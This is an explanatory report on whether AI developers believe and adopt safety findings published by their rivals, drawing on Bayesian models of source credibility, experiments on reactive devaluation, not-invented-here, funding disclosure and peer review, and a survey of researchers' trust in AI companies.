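# How AI developers receive safety findings, mitigations and incident reports published by their rivals

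## What a source effect is, and when discounting a rival is reasonable

The companies that build the most capable AI systems publish much of what outsiders know about the dangers of those systems. The main developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, along with Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. They compete for customers, staff and investment. They publish evaluations (tests of what a model can do or tends to do), incident reports (accounts of misuse, break-ins or failures) and mitigations (measures that lower a risk, such as a filter on dangerous requests). Third-party evaluators, organisations other than the developer that test models or investigate incidents, also publish findings. The best known are METR, a non-profit research group in California, and the British government's AI Security Institute.

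Much of this material would be most useful to a rival developer, a company that competes with the publisher to build frontier models (the most capable models of their day). A rival's engineers run similar models and can judge the work, but they also have reasons to suspect it because the publisher competes with them for customers. Whether they believe, test, copy or dismiss a finding may depend partly on who published it.

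A source effect is a change in how much people believe a finding, or act on it, caused by who published it rather than by its content. If engineers at Google ignore an OpenAI paper because its sample was tiny, and would have ignored the same paper from a university, there is no source effect, even if it looks like rivalry.

It is hard to see from outside a company whether it believes a finding, so it helps to look at uptake, which is what the company does with the finding. Uptake has four degrees. Suppose a developer reports that a certain kind of prompt gets past its own model's safeguards. A rival acknowledges the finding if it mentions the report in public, checks it if it tries the prompt on its own models, and adopts it if it changes its safeguards in response. The finding becomes a standing requirement if the rival writes the test into its safety framework (the policy that ties dangerous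 capabilities to required safeguards), so that no model ships without passing. Companies can skip degrees, for example by copying a rival's fix without ever mentioning it.

Recipients also sort publishers into an in-group, whom they see as on their own side, and an out-group, whom they don't. These groups need not match who works for which company. A safety researcher at one developer may feel closer to safety researchers at another than to her own company's sales department.

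### Justified discount and bias

*Argument Content and Argument Source* (Hahn, Harris and Corner, 2009) argues that the source of a claim is part of the evidence for it, and that probability theory determines how much the source should count. Advice on a medical treatment deserves more weight from a doctor than from an anonymous blog, and people reasonably judge a claim about climate change differently when it comes from a manufacturer of high-emission products. Critical thinking textbooks have long treated an attack on the speaker as a fallacy, reasoning that an argument should stand on its own, but the paper argues that this is often the wrong standard.

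A source's credibility depends on its expertise and its trustworthiness, and it can have one without the other. Rival developers usually have the expertise, since few others have frontier models to test, but their trustworthiness is in doubt. A company gains if customers believe that its model is safe or that a competitor's is not, and perhaps also if legislators come to believe that only large firms can handle the technology. A reader who knows of these incentives is justified in discounting the company's claims accordingly.

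Bias is the doubt a reader would still have about a rival's work even if they knew the rival's incentives had not distorted it. Psychologists have studied forms of it called reactive devaluation (rating a proposal lower because an opponent made it) and not-invented-here (resisting knowledge from outside one's group or firm).

The two kinds of doubt occupy separate places in a formula from Thaler (2020), in *The Fake News Effect*. It gives a reader's confidence that a source is truthful after a message from it, in log odds (the logarithm of the chance that something is so divided by the chance that it is not):

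log odds after the message = log odds before + log(likelihood ratio) + φ × (motive)

The likelihood ratio is the probability of getting this message from a truthful source, divided by the probability of getting it from an untruthful one. A justified discount belongs in the first two terms. The last term represents what the reader would like to be true, and φ measures how much that preference sways the reader's judgment. φ is zero for an unbiased reader.

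Thaler then built an experiment in which the middle term drops out. About 1,000 Americans answered numerical questions on nine politicised topics, such as crime and gun laws, each giving a figure that they thought equally likely to be too high or too low. They then saw a message that the true answer was above, or below, their figure. The message came at random from a source that was always right or one that was always wrong, and they had to judge which. Because participants considered "above" and "below" equally likely, the message contained no information about the source, and an unbiased person would give the same answer either way. But participants thought messages that suited their party were 9 percentage points more likely to come from the truthful source (standard error 0.6), and a preregistered replication on a new sample a year later confirmed the result.

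A moderate bias of this kind remains even when there is no legitimate reason for doubt. But the sources in the experiment were unnamed, and people responded to whether the message was welcome, so extending the result to engineers who read a competitor's safety report is an inference.

### A worked example with invented numbers

By Bayes' theorem, a reader should update on a report by multiplying their odds that the claim is true by the likelihood ratio. This ratio is the probability of the report if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. All the figures that follow are invented.

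A reader might start with even odds that a new filter stops a certain class of attack. A neutral laboratory would report success with probability 0.9 if the filter works and 0.1 if it does not, so its report of success multiplies the odds by 9 and raises the reader's belief from 0.5 to 0.90. The company that sells the filter would also report success with probability 0.9 if it works, but with probability 0.45 if it does not, because a company can pick its favourable tests and leave the others unpublished. Its report therefore only doubles the odds, and belief rises to 0.67. This 23-point difference is a source effect. It can arise even when the two reports are identical, and it involves no bias.

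A model by the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann can explain where a figure like 0.45 comes from. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) describes the model, in which a reliable source reports the truth and an unreliable one reports without regard to it. The neutral laboratory's figures fit a source that has a 0.8 chance of being reliable and otherwise reports success half the time. The seller's figures fit a source that has a 0.45 chance of being reliable and otherwise reports success about 82% of the time. A reader can therefore argue separately about how often the company's testing tracks the truth and what the company would announce when it does not.

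In this model trust also moves with the message. If the neutral laboratory reports something to which the reader had given a probability of only 0.1, belief in the claim rises to 0.5, but belief that the laboratory is reliable falls from 0.80 to 0.44. Alarming or surprising safety findings would then cost even honest publishers some trust. People do seem to reason in this direction. In a pair of experiments by Collins and colleagues, 99 participants rated claims and 131 rated sources. The materials included a nurse or a drug addict who recommends either plenty to drink or valium for a bad cough. Participants lowered their opinion of a source after an unexpected claim, and they gave a message more weight when they thought its source reliable. (The claims were everyday ones and nothing hung on the answers.)

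A related model by Erik Olsson and Staffan Angere also allows for an "anti-reliable" source, one whose word counts as evidence for the opposite. Collins and colleagues report that groups in simulations with that model typically split into hostile camps. A rival's incentives alone rarely justify treating it as anti-reliable. Even if a company exaggerates its successes, its report should leave the reader a little more confident than silence would have, as long as the company reports success more often when the filter works than when it fails. A recipient who becomes less confident after hearing good news from a rival needs evidence that the rival tends to say the opposite of what is true. Without such evidence, bias more likely explains the drop in confidence.

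Another reason for suspicion is unrelated to taking sides. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) compares two text messages asking for money, one from a relative and one from an acquaintance. The first makes the recipient worry about the relative, while the second looks like a scam. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a relative would ask with probability 0.5 if in need and 0.05 if not, and an acquaintance with probability 0.01 if in need and 0.001 if not. Either request is then 10 times as likely if the sender is in need. If there is also a 1 per cent chance that the sender is a swindler who always asks, that ratio drops to about 8.5 for the relative and 1.8 for the acquaintance. A company sharing a security finding with its competitors for the first time is in the acquaintance's position.

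Suppose another team tests the filter independently and also reports success, again with a likelihood ratio of 9. The reader who had heard from the neutral laboratory moves to odds of 81:1, a belief of 0.99, and the reader who had heard from the seller moves to 18:1, or 0.95. The gap between them shrinks from 23 points to 4, though the seller's incentives haven't changed. This is why verifiability matters, meaning how far a recipient can check a claim without trusting its author. When outsiders have access to the code, the data or the model, they can run this second test. Otherwise, the reader who heard from the seller stays at 0.67.

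The arithmetic holds only if the second team is independent. *Coherence, Belief Expansion and Bayesian Networks* gives the condition for sources that are better than chance but imperfect: given whether the claim is true, one source's report must not depend on the others' reports. A team that borrows the seller's test set and scoring program fails this condition, since a flaw in either would produce the same success twice. If the second report was bound to follow from the first, its ratio is 1 and belief does not change.

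Whether a developer adopts a rival's finding depends on costs as well as belief. Suppose a safety filter costs 8 to install and is worth 10 to the developer if it works and nothing if it doesn't, and a conclusive trial costs 1. If the developer puts the probability that the filter works at 0.90, it does best to install it at once, for an expected gain of 1.0 against 0.8 if it runs the trial first. At 0.67, installing at once loses 1.3 on average, while running the trial and installing only if it succeeds gains 0.3. The name on the report has changed the rational response from installing the filter to testing it first. An outsider who saw only that the developer held back might easily mistake this for hostility.

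### Admissions against interest

The seller can raise a reader's belief well above 0.67 by reporting something that hurts its own interests. Such a statement, called an admission against interest, is more credible because it harms whoever makes it. Suppose the company announces that its own filter let attackers through. Companies dislike publishing their failures, so the probability of the announcement is only 0.3 even if the failure happened. If it did not happen, the probability is 0.01, because few firms would invent a failure of their own. The ratio is 30, so a reader who began at 0.5 ends at 0.97, above the 0.90 that followed the neutral laboratory's good news.

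American courts rely on similar reasoning. *Rule 804. Exceptions to the Rule Against Hearsay*, in the Federal Rules of Evidence, lets a court admit an earlier statement by someone who cannot testify if it ran so strongly against that person's financial or legal interest that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it. In a criminal case, a statement that exposes the speaker to prosecution also needs supporting evidence. In *Williamson v. United States* (1994), the US Supreme Court held that judges must apply the against-interest test to each remark separately.

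That restriction also works well for incident reports, which tend to mix damaging and flattering statements. If a developer writes "Our system got into another company's server" and then "Our staff noticed within the hour," readers should give the extra credit only to the first statement.

The result in the example depends on the 0.01. If a firm would make the announcement falsely with probability 0.1, the ratio falls to 3 and belief rises only to 0.75. For AI developers, people can reasonably dispute this number, because a statement that one's own model is dangerously good at something also advertises the model. Before trusting such a statement as much as a confession, a reader has to work out whether making it harmed the company.

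### Why public cases rarely identify a source effect

The cleanest way to measure a source effect is to vary the source of a text while keeping its words the same, so that any difference in how readers' opinions change can be attributed to the source. Hovland and Weiss (1951) did this with affirmative and negative texts on four controversial topics, including whether antihistamine drugs should stay on sale without a prescription. They presented each text with a "trustworthy" source in one version and an "untrustworthy" source in another. No published experiment appears to have run such a test with the staff of AI developers. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) applies similar logic by setting equally plausible facts from newspapers, government and social media against each other, but it tests language models, whose preferences are weak evidence about those of a rival's security team.

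Even an experiment that randomly swaps the names measures only the combined effect of reasonable discounting and bias. *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* (Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, 2020) makes this objection to political experiments that present the same information with the endorsement of one party or the other. Swapping the party affects the reader's political motivation, but it can also change what the reader infers about the quality of the information, and the experimenter cannot tell which of the two caused the difference in responses. Thaler avoids this problem, but only by removing the names.

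Public cases are far from either design. One developer might describe an attack in March, attach its logs, and see competitors respond within a week. Another might describe a similar attack in June without logs and get no response. The two reports differ in content, timing, evidence and source. Competitors may respect the first company more, the logs may have made the difference, or the March report may already have led everyone to fix the weakness. A common cause can also look like uptake. If a regulator writes to every developer in the same week, they may all tighten their controls without any of them having accepted a competitor's claims.

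Companies' public statements are also weak evidence. An executive who mocks a competitor's warning is talking to customers, investors and legislators, and the company's engineers may still be searching their own systems for traces of the attack. A company can also praise a finding and change nothing. Because firms seldom announce what they have copied, acknowledgement is much easier to observe than checking or adoption, and a count of public statements will probably miss unannounced adoption.

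A few situations come closer to testing for a source effect. A rival may publish a finding that a neutral evaluator later publishes with the same evidence, or internal documents may record why engineers acted. Otherwise, a public case can show what a recipient did and when, but the publisher's identity is still one of several possible causes.

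## Experiments outside AI on rivals, sponsors and famous names

Researchers in other fields have run kinds of tests that nobody seems to have run on AI developers. Psychologists have attributed a peace plan to an enemy, journals have shown or hidden authors' names, and management scholars have tracked ideas passing between companies. Their results conflict on whether people reject what a competitor knows. Much of the conflict seems to depend on what the recipient would lose by accepting it.

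### Not invented here

Research engineers have long complained about not-invented-here syndrome, a team's habit of ignoring anything it did not come up with itself. *An Empirical Test of the Not Invented Here (NIH) Syndrome* (Katz and Allen, 1980) describes a team with the syndrome as believing that it has a monopoly on knowledge in its specialty and that its competitors are too far behind to produce anything important. Katz and Allen published the study in a journal as *Investigating the Not Invented Here (NIH) syndrome* (1982), and researchers still cite it as the standard test of the idea.

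Katz and Allen studied a large American corporation's research facility, which had 345 professional staff, and obtained complete data on 50 project groups. On one randomly chosen day a week, for 15 weeks, the staff listed everyone they had talked to about work. Nine managers scored the projects they knew well on a scale from 1 to 7. Katz and Allen compared these scores with the average time each group's members had spent on the project.

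Groups with an average below a year and a half scored 4.29. Those between 1.5 and 5 years scored between 4.8 and 4.9, and those at five years or more scored 4.07. Older engineers do not explain the decline. Among the longer-running groups, once Katz and Allen held time on the project constant, the members' average age had almost no relation to the score (a correlation of −0.08). They also fitted a curve, in which T is the average number of years on the project:

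performance = 4.89 × T^0.27 × e^(−0.10T)

The middle term rises quickly and then flattens, which Katz and Allen attribute to members learning to work together. The last term lowers the score by roughly a tenth each year, which they suggest may be due to the not-invented-here syndrome. The curve peaks at 0.27/0.10, or 2.7 years. It accounts for over 80 per cent of the variation in scores they had already smoothed with a moving average, but smoothing makes almost any sensible curve appear to fit well.

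Whether the older teams were rejecting outsiders is much less clear. Katz and Allen knew only who had talked to whom, so they could not tell whether anyone had turned down an outside idea. Among the 30 groups that averaged at least 2.5 years of tenure, the older ones talked less with professionals outside the company, such as those at universities, consulting firms and professional societies (a correlation of −0.32). But they also talked less among themselves (−0.39). This surprised Katz and Allen, since a team that thinks it knows best should rely more on its own members. In the 12 development projects among these groups, the loss of contact with outside professionals explained none of the link between long tenure and poor scores. Contact with other divisions of the company, such as marketing and manufacturing, explained about half of it.

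So this is better evidence that settled teams lose touch than that they look down on rivals. *The Influence of Group Longevity on Project Communication and Project Performance* (Katz, 1980), also based on 50 research groups, similarly concludes that stable teams become insulated from information both inside and outside their company. A safety team at an AI developer could miss a competitor's finding this way without anyone having judged it. The remedy might be as modest as having a few "gatekeepers", people who keep up with outside technology for everyone else. Katz and Allen thought that development teams rely on them, and none of the five development groups with an average tenure of five years or more had one. Teams that mixed old and new members did best, so the regular movement of staff between AI companies probably reduces this isolation.

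### Reactive devaluation

The evidence that people reject rivals' proposals outright comes from experiments about political enemies. In the last years of the Cold War, the psychologist Constance Stillinger and her colleagues asked American pedestrians about a plan for drastic cuts to both superpowers' nuclear arms. When the researchers credited the plan to President Ronald Reagan, 90 per cent said that it was even-handed or favoured the United States. The figure was 80 per cent when they credited it to unnamed policy analysts and 44 per cent when they credited it to the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, so naming Gorbachev lowered it far more than naming Reagan raised it.

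Ross and Stillinger (1991), in *Barriers to Conflict Resolution*, argued that people value a proposal less just because the other side has offered it, an effect they called reactive devaluation. In another of the group's experiments, Stanford students compared two plans for withdrawing the university's investments from apartheid South Africa, and tended to think less of whichever plan the university was supposedly about to adopt. This suggests that the act of offering matters even when the same party is behind both plans.

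Maoz, Ward and colleagues (2002) used the method in an ongoing conflict in *Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal*. Israeli Jews rated a peace plan that Israelis had written lower when told it came from the Palestinians than when told it came from the Israeli government. In the next study, Israeli Jews and Israeli Arabs both rated a Palestinian plan lower when they believed it came from the other side.

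But people also discounted a plan from their own elected government when they disagreed with its politics. When Maoz and colleagues credited a proposal to Israel's government, which was dovish at the time, Arabs and Jewish "hawks" both thought that it served their opponents better than their own side, while Jewish "doves" did not. Something similar could happen inside an AI company, where some employees sympathise with a competitor's approach to safety and others regard it as marketing. The competitor's name might then matter less than which camp the reader belongs to.

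A last study by Maoz and colleagues looked at whether people interpret the terms of a proposal differently depending on who wrote it. For instance, an invented clause about "security arrangements" could sound like protection from one author and occupation from the other. Readers would then be judging different proposals, even though the words were the same. If that happens with safety reports, a rival's name should hurt vague claims more than specific ones. Readers have to decide for themselves what "Our safeguards proved robust" means, while a success rate on a named set of attacks leaves less to interpret.

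These results don't show that the people in the experiments were unreasonable. *Preferring balanced vs advantageous peace agreements* (2010) points out that "what is good for them is bad for us" can be a sensible inference when the value of a proposal is uncertain. A pedestrian in the 1980s could hardly work out the military effect of an arms treaty, but could guess that Gorbachev would not have offered one that hurt his own country. People do use such clues. In *The effect of news coverage concerning the opponents' reaction*, Israeli-Jewish respondents read about a concession that Israel had proposed, and their rating of it depended on whether the news report said that the other side had accepted or rejected it. The difficulty of telling bias from reasonable inference, which Tappin and colleagues raised about political endorsements, also applies to the original reactive devaluation experiments.

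The results also concern offers made in bargaining, where one side's gain may well be the other's loss. Some exchanges between AI developers are similar. If one company proposes a common testing standard, its competitors have good reason to ask whether the standard favors that company's products. A report that a certain prompt gets past safeguards is different, because it requires no concession and the recipient can try the prompt. It would be a mistake to apply the 36 points to findings of this kind.

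In *Why Negotiations Fail*, Mnookin (1993) lists reactive devaluation as one of four common barriers to agreement and suggests that neutral third parties may help overcome it when two sides are actually bargaining.

### Managers who prefer a competitor's ideas

By contrast, Menon and Pfeffer (2003) argue in *Valuing Internal vs. External Knowledge* that managers frequently value an outsider's knowledge above that of their own colleagues. They introduce the argument with the example of W. Edwards Deming, an American whose quality-control methods American managers largely ignored until Japanese companies adopted them and began to beat their American competitors.

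They came across the pattern by accident at Fresh Choice, a Californian chain of salad restaurants. Zoopa, a small Seattle chain whose founders had the idea while sitting in a Fresh Choice restaurant, had copied the Fresh Choice concept and improved on it. Fresh Choice then copied Zoopa. It tried out Zoopa's roast chicken and pizza, opened a restaurant with a similar open kitchen, and borrowed Zoopa's hiring and training materials. Its executives described Zoopa's people as bright and creative.

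Fresh Choice's executives admired Zoopa less after the company bought it in 1997. They could now see how it worked from the inside, and they complained about waste and high food costs. They focused on cutting those costs and lost most of their interest in the service they had once tried to imitate. Within three months of the purchase, all three Zoopa general managers who had joined the company were gone.

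Menon and Pfeffer found the same thing in reverse at Xerox. Scientists at the company's research centre in Palo Alto had developed Documents.com, a web service that charged users per click to print, summarise or translate a document. One Xerox executive called it an "ugly baby", and by 1999 the company had stopped funding it. Then an outside firm, Impresse, drew attention with a similar service. Xerox sent two managers to assess Impresse as a possible partner or purchase, and they described it as focused and elegant.

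Each case helps make up for a weakness in the other. Fresh Choice might have lost interest because it had already learned all it could from Zoopa, but that can't explain why Xerox warmed to an idea over time. Xerox's change of mind, however, may have been partly justified, because in 1999 it had better evidence as well as a different source. By the time Impresse appeared, investors had put money behind the idea, and the research centre's chief scientist admitted that three years earlier "it was not clear if it was the right idea".

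The surveys that accompany the cases vary in quality. In one, 42 mid-career managers rated learning from outside their organisation as more important to it than learning from inside (4.3 versus 3.9 on a five-point scale). But "outside" included customers and firms in other industries, so the ratings are weak evidence about learning from competitors.

A scenario given to 110 business students comes closer. The students imagined running a hotel chain and evaluating two managers with similar results. One had introduced services that another hotel in the chain already offered, and the other had taken them from the chief competitor. The students rated the manager who borrowed from the competitor as more competent (5.1 against 4.3 on a seven-point scale) and more creative (4.6 against 3.8). They also thought he had gained more status, and gave him an average bonus of $57.10 out of a possible $100,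 against $42.31 for the other. Every student judged both managers, which probably made the contrast more obvious than it would be at work. Still, if real bosses reward people this way, ambitious employees have a reason to look for ideas outside their own company.

One of the two explanations Menon and Pfeffer offer is scarcity. People see a competitor's finished product but know every flaw in their colleagues' drafts, and whatever is hard to get tends to look more valuable. Similarly, an AI developer's engineers remember the failed runs behind their own safety research but see a rival's work as a polished paper. This complicates the case for verifiability. Publishing code and logs lets competitors confirm a finding but also see its untidy parts, and some of them may think less of the work as a result, which is no bad thing if they admired it because they didn't know its flaws.

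The other explanation is status, and it needs more room because later experiments tested it directly.

### Threat, status and self-affirmation

Suppose two engineers at one company want the same promotion. If one adopts the other's method, she concedes in front of their manager that he had the better idea. She can avoid this by ignoring the method or finding fault with it, which may work because the manager's judgment is subjective. Neither tactic will work against a competing company, because customers will keep buying the better product whatever she says about it. Her best response is to learn how it works. Borrowing from the competitor also doesn't hurt her chances of promotion, and may even make her look vigilant.

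In *Tainted Knowledge vs. Tempting Knowledge*, Menon, Thompson and Choi (2006) used this reasoning to predict that feeling threatened would make people avoid the ideas of a rival inside their organisation and pursue those of a rival outside it. They ran three studies. A summary of the same title from Chicago Booth, the business school where Menon worked, describes how business students wrote about their own experiences of rivalry, rated their emotional reactions, and said how much time and money they would spend on learning about a rival's ideas.

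As predicted, the first study found that people who felt more threatened by an internal rival were more likely to avoid that rival's knowledge, while people who felt more threatened by an external rival were more likely to pursue it. In the second study, which looked at the kind of threat involved, people expected to lose more personal status by using an internal rival's knowledge than an external rival's, and they valued the internal rival's knowledge less for that reason.

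The third study tried to change the pattern through self-affirmation, an exercise in which people write a few sentences about a quality they value in themselves. *The Psychology of Self-Defense*, by Sherman and Cohen, reviews the theory that people become less defensive about a threat when they feel secure in their own worth. After the exercise, participants were more willing to acknowledge good ideas from internal rivals but less eager to seek ideas from external ones. Their interest in external rivals had come partly from feeling threatened by them, and the exercise reduced that feeling.

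The kind of praise may matter as well. *The promise and peril of self-affirmation in de-escalation of commitment* (Sivanathan, Molden and colleagues, 2008) studied people deciding whether to keep investing in a failing choice. Affirming a quality unrelated to the decision made them more willing to stop, but affirming their skill at making decisions made them more likely to carry on. If both results hold for AI companies, a safety team that has just congratulated itself on its safety record could be less inclined to look at what its competitors have found. This inference rests on students' answers to hypothetical questions, and no one has tested it on such a team.

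Research on colleagues supports the idea that status threat drives hostility at work. Reh, Tröster and Van Quaquebeke (2018), in *Keeping (future) rivals down*, found that people undermine coworkers who seem likely to overtake them, and Briker and colleagues replicated the result with new data in 2019. Cambridge Judge Business School's *How different types of envy affect workplace ideas* describes research in which peers may treat a colleague's creative success as their own relative loss. This work concerns rivals within an organisation, so it supports only half of the pattern. The evidence for the other half, that threat makes people pursue an outside competitor's ideas, comes mainly from Menon's own studies.

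That half may be only partly good news for safety. AI developers are external rivals and certainly feel threatened by one another, but the ideas in these studies promised an advantage, such as a better menu or a more popular service. A safety measure often costs money and may slow a product down, so fear of losing customers gives a company less reason to copy it. The fear should give a company more reason to use a finding about a shared danger, such as an attack that could hit any developer next.

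AI developers may also resemble colleagues more than restaurant chains do. Their researchers change employers, attend the same conferences and care what their peers think of them, and several of the companies compete to be seen as the most responsible. A researcher who adopts a competitor's safety method may therefore lose some status, as Menon and her coauthors found within firms. It is not known which effect is stronger.

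### Who paid for the research

Doctors regularly read research paid for by companies that profit from a favourable result. Kesselheim and colleagues (2012), in *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*, measured how much the funder's name affects doctors' judgement of a trial. They sent American internists summaries of trials of three invented drugs, and 269 replied. The summaries described trials of low, medium or high rigour. Some named a drug company as the funder, some named the National Institutes of Health (the main public funder of medical research in the United States), and the rest mentioned no funder.

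The odds that a doctor would be more willing to prescribe the drug were about three times as high after a high-rigour trial as after a medium-rigour one (odds ratio 3.07). Naming a company as the funder cut those odds by about a third compared with naming no funder (0.68), and by about half compared with naming the public funder (0.52). Doctors also rated the company-funded trials as less rigorous, even though the methods described were the same.

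The penalty for company funding was similar at every level of rigour, so the odds ratios roughly multiply. The odds for a high-rigour company trial should therefore be about 1.6 times (3.07 × 0.52) those for a medium-rigour public one. This suggests that a company with something to sell can overcome the penalty by doing better work, at least with readers trained to recognise it.

It is reasonable to discount company-sponsored trials somewhat. In the systematic review *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome*, Lundh and colleagues (2017) found that company-sponsored studies of drugs and devices reported favourable results about 27 per cent more often than other studies did. Discounting strong and weak trials equally is harder to justify, because strict methods leave a sponsor less room to tilt the result. Jeffrey Drazen, then editor of the journal that published the experiment, made a similar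 complaint in an editorial and urged doctors to judge a trial by its design and data. The doctors could reply that even a rigorous trial may be the one success that a company chose to publish out of several attempts.

An AI developer reporting on its own filter has an incentive similar to the drug company's, so readers seem likely to discount its findings in a similar way. But drug companies don't compete with doctors, so the experiment measures only suspicion of a seller. An engineer at a rival developer might also be hostile, or might make up for her suspicion by knowing better how to check the findings.

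### Famous and unknown authors

*Reviewer Bias in Single- versus Double-Blind Peer Review* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017) reports an experiment on how authors' names and institutions affected reviews at a computer science conference on web search and data mining. Each of 500 submissions went to four reviewers, two who could see the authors' names and institutions and two who could not. Seeing these details multiplied the odds of a positive recommendation by 1.63 for papers with a famous author, 1.58 for those from top universities and 2.10 for those from top companies.

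Names also affected which papers reviewers chose to read. Before reviewing began, they could bid for the papers they wanted. Those who saw names bid for 22 per cent fewer papers and favoured ones from leading universities and companies. A little-known group that finds a flaw in an AI model may likewise struggle to get its evidence read.

The exact figures are open to dispute. Stelmakh, Shah and Singh (2019) showed in *On Testing for Biases in Peer Review* that the statistical test behind them can report a bias where none exists, for instance when reviewers' scores are noisy measures of a paper's quality. A simpler experiment in medicine found an effect in the same direction as the conference result. In *Single-blind vs Double-blind Peer Review in the Setting of Author Prestige*, Okike and colleagues (2016) sent an invented paper to 119 reviewers for an orthopaedics journal. Of the reviewers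 who saw that its supposed authors came from prestigious institutions, 87 per cent recommended acceptance, compared with 68 per cent of those who saw no names.

Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Nobel and Novice*, found a much larger gap. Vernon Smith, who won the 2002 Nobel prize in economics, had written a finance paper with Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher. The team invited more than 3,300 researchers to review it and received 534 reviews. Reviewers saw Smith's name alone, Inoua's name alone, or no name. Twenty-three per cent recommended rejection when they saw Smith's name, 48 per cent when they saw none, and 65 per cent when they saw Inoua's.

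Both men had co-written the paper, so the researchers could vary the name without inventing an author. A reviewer short of time might reasonably take Smith's record as a sign of quality, but the 42-point gap suggests that the paper's content had little influence, even though reviewers had all of it to judge. The experiment used only one paper, a theoretical one whose merit reviewers could argue about. Names probably count for less when a reader can run a test and see the result.

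An AI developer's rivals are often famous, as OpenAI and Google DeepMind are. None of these experiments varied both fame and rivalry, so they can't show which would matter more. They do suggest that an unknown outsider could have a harder time than either company getting a finding accepted.

### Learning from other people's failures

Findings about danger often begin with a failure, and there is some evidence that organisations learn more from failures than from successes. Madsen and Desai (2010) found this in *Failing to Learn?*, a study of orbital rocket launches, where failures are expensive and hard to hide. What launch organisations learned from failures also faded more slowly, and the size of a failure affected how much they learned from it.

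In *Learning from My Success and from Others' Failure*, KC, Staats and Gino (2013) followed 71 heart surgeons over ten years, through more than 6,500 operations with a technique that was new to them. The surgeons improved more after their own successes than after their own failures, but they learned more from a colleague's failures than from a colleague's successes. KC and his coauthors explain this by the way people assign blame. A surgeon may put her own bad result down to a difficult patient or bad luck, which leaves her nothing to correct. When a colleague gets a bad result, she is more likely to ask what he did wrong.

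(Harvard revoked Francesca Gino's tenure in 2025 after an investigation concluded that data in four other papers had been manipulated, which she denies. The surgery study was not among them.)

The surgeons' behaviour also fits the status mechanism, although the study did not test it. A surgeon who learns from a colleague's success has to concede that the colleague did better, but learning from a failure requires no such concession. On this reasoning, competitors should accept a developer's account of its own break-in more readily than its account of a clever new safeguard. The break-in account would also be more credible because it is an admission against the developer's interest.

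The comparison with AI is limited because the people in these studies had a fairly complete list of failures to learn from. Hospitals record how patients fare after an operation, and everyone can see a failed launch. AI developers largely choose which of their own failures to publish, so competitors can learn only from the failures they hear about. Developers can also disagree about whether an incident was a failure at all.

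## Whom AI researchers trust and cite, across camps and countries

No published experiment appears to have put different names on the same AI safety finding, so the evidence about AI researchers is less direct. It comes from a survey of which companies researchers trust, counts of who cites and writes with whom, and the results American government testers have published on Chinese models. These sources can show where the boundaries between groups lie, but not the effect of a name by itself.

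*Whose Facts Win?*, which tested language models rather than people, distinguishes presumed from reputed credibility, and the distinction helps to sort this evidence. Presumed credibility is based on general assumptions about sources of a given kind, and reputed credibility on what third parties report about a particular source. A researcher who distrusts a company because it is Chinese is judging its presumed credibility. One who distrusts it because an outside laboratory broke its safeguards is judging its reputed credibility, and then has to decide whether to trust the laboratory.

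### Which companies researchers trusted in 2019

Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. They emailed 3,030 researchers in September and October 2019, and 524 (17 per cent) answered at least part of the questionnaire. They asked each respondent to imagine five organisations, drawn at random from a longer list, in a position to shape advanced AI. Respondents rated how much they would trust each one to act in the public's best interests, from 0 (no trust at all) to 3 (a great deal).

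The table gives the average ratings for the ten companies on the list, from all respondents and from those who took their first degree in the United States or China.

| Company | All respondents | First degree in the US | First degree in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.50 | 1.44 | 1.81 |
| Microsoft | 1.43 | 1.38 | 1.90 |
| DeepMind | 1.37 | 1.31 | 1.60 |
| Google | 1.35 | 1.41 | 1.71 |
| Apple | 1.05 | 1.00 | 1.67 |
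| Amazon | 0.88 | 0.90 | 1.06 |
| Tencent | 0.69 | 0.54 | 1.59 |
| Facebook | 0.58 | 0.55 | 1.10 |
| Alibaba | 0.57 | 0.41 | 1.31 |
| Baidu | 0.50 | 0.44 | 1.00 |

The top four are too close to rank, since each average has a standard error of 0.07 to 0.09. All ten companies scored well below non-governmental scientific organisations (2.12) and intergovernmental research bodies such as CERN (2.08). The Partnership on AI, a consortium of technology companies, academics and civil society groups, scored 1.89. Researchers seemed to trust companies more when they act within such a body than when they act alone.

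Nationality mattered, but not as simple loyalty. Respondents with an American first degree rated the seven Western companies 1.14 on average and the three Chinese ones 0.46. Those with a Chinese first degree gave 1.55 and 1.30. They trusted Chinese companies far more than the other group did, yet they trusted Western companies more as well, and still put them slightly ahead. (Only 9 to 21 people with Chinese degrees rated each company, and few of the respondents worked in China.)

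The ratings show no consistent sign that rivalry makes industry researchers trust the leading AI companies less than academics do. Industry researchers rated OpenAI lower (1.21 against 1.55), but only 19 of them rated it and the gap could be chance. The two groups nearly agreed on DeepMind (1.39 and 1.41), and industry researchers trusted Microsoft slightly more (1.54 against 1.41). The comparison is weak because "industry" includes both a company's own staff and its competitors'.

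These ratings are out of date. They were collected before Anthropic and xAI existed, three years before ChatGPT, and only six months after OpenAI announced its move away from pure non-profit status. They also measure trust in a company's intentions, which is different from belief in its findings. Respondents rated Facebook the least trustworthy of the American companies, but researchers across the field use and cite PyTorch, a software library Facebook created, and they can check whether it works without trusting Facebook's motives.

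Zhang and colleagues also asked what researchers should publish. Eighty-four per cent of respondents said that authors must always share a high-level description of their methods, but only 22 per cent said the same of the trained model. Support for compulsory sharing was also weaker for code and training data, which, like the model, let others verify a result.

### What a citation shows

In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Gnewuch and Ruas (2025) analysed 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences, with data up to 2022, and grouped them by the type of funder each acknowledged. Papers with industry funding had a median of 86 citations, compared with 44 for those with only public or non-profit funding and 10 for those that named no funder.

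So company money doesn't seem to put AI researchers off citing a paper, whereas it made doctors mark down otherwise identical drug trials. But the papers here were not identical. Companies can afford larger experiments, they hire researchers who are already well known, and they release tools and datasets that other people have to cite. The funder also explains little of the difference between one paper and the next. Gnewuch and Ruas report a correlation of 0.133 between funding type and citations, which would account for about 2 per cent of the variation. (They give 13.3 per cent, apparently because they did not square the correlation.)

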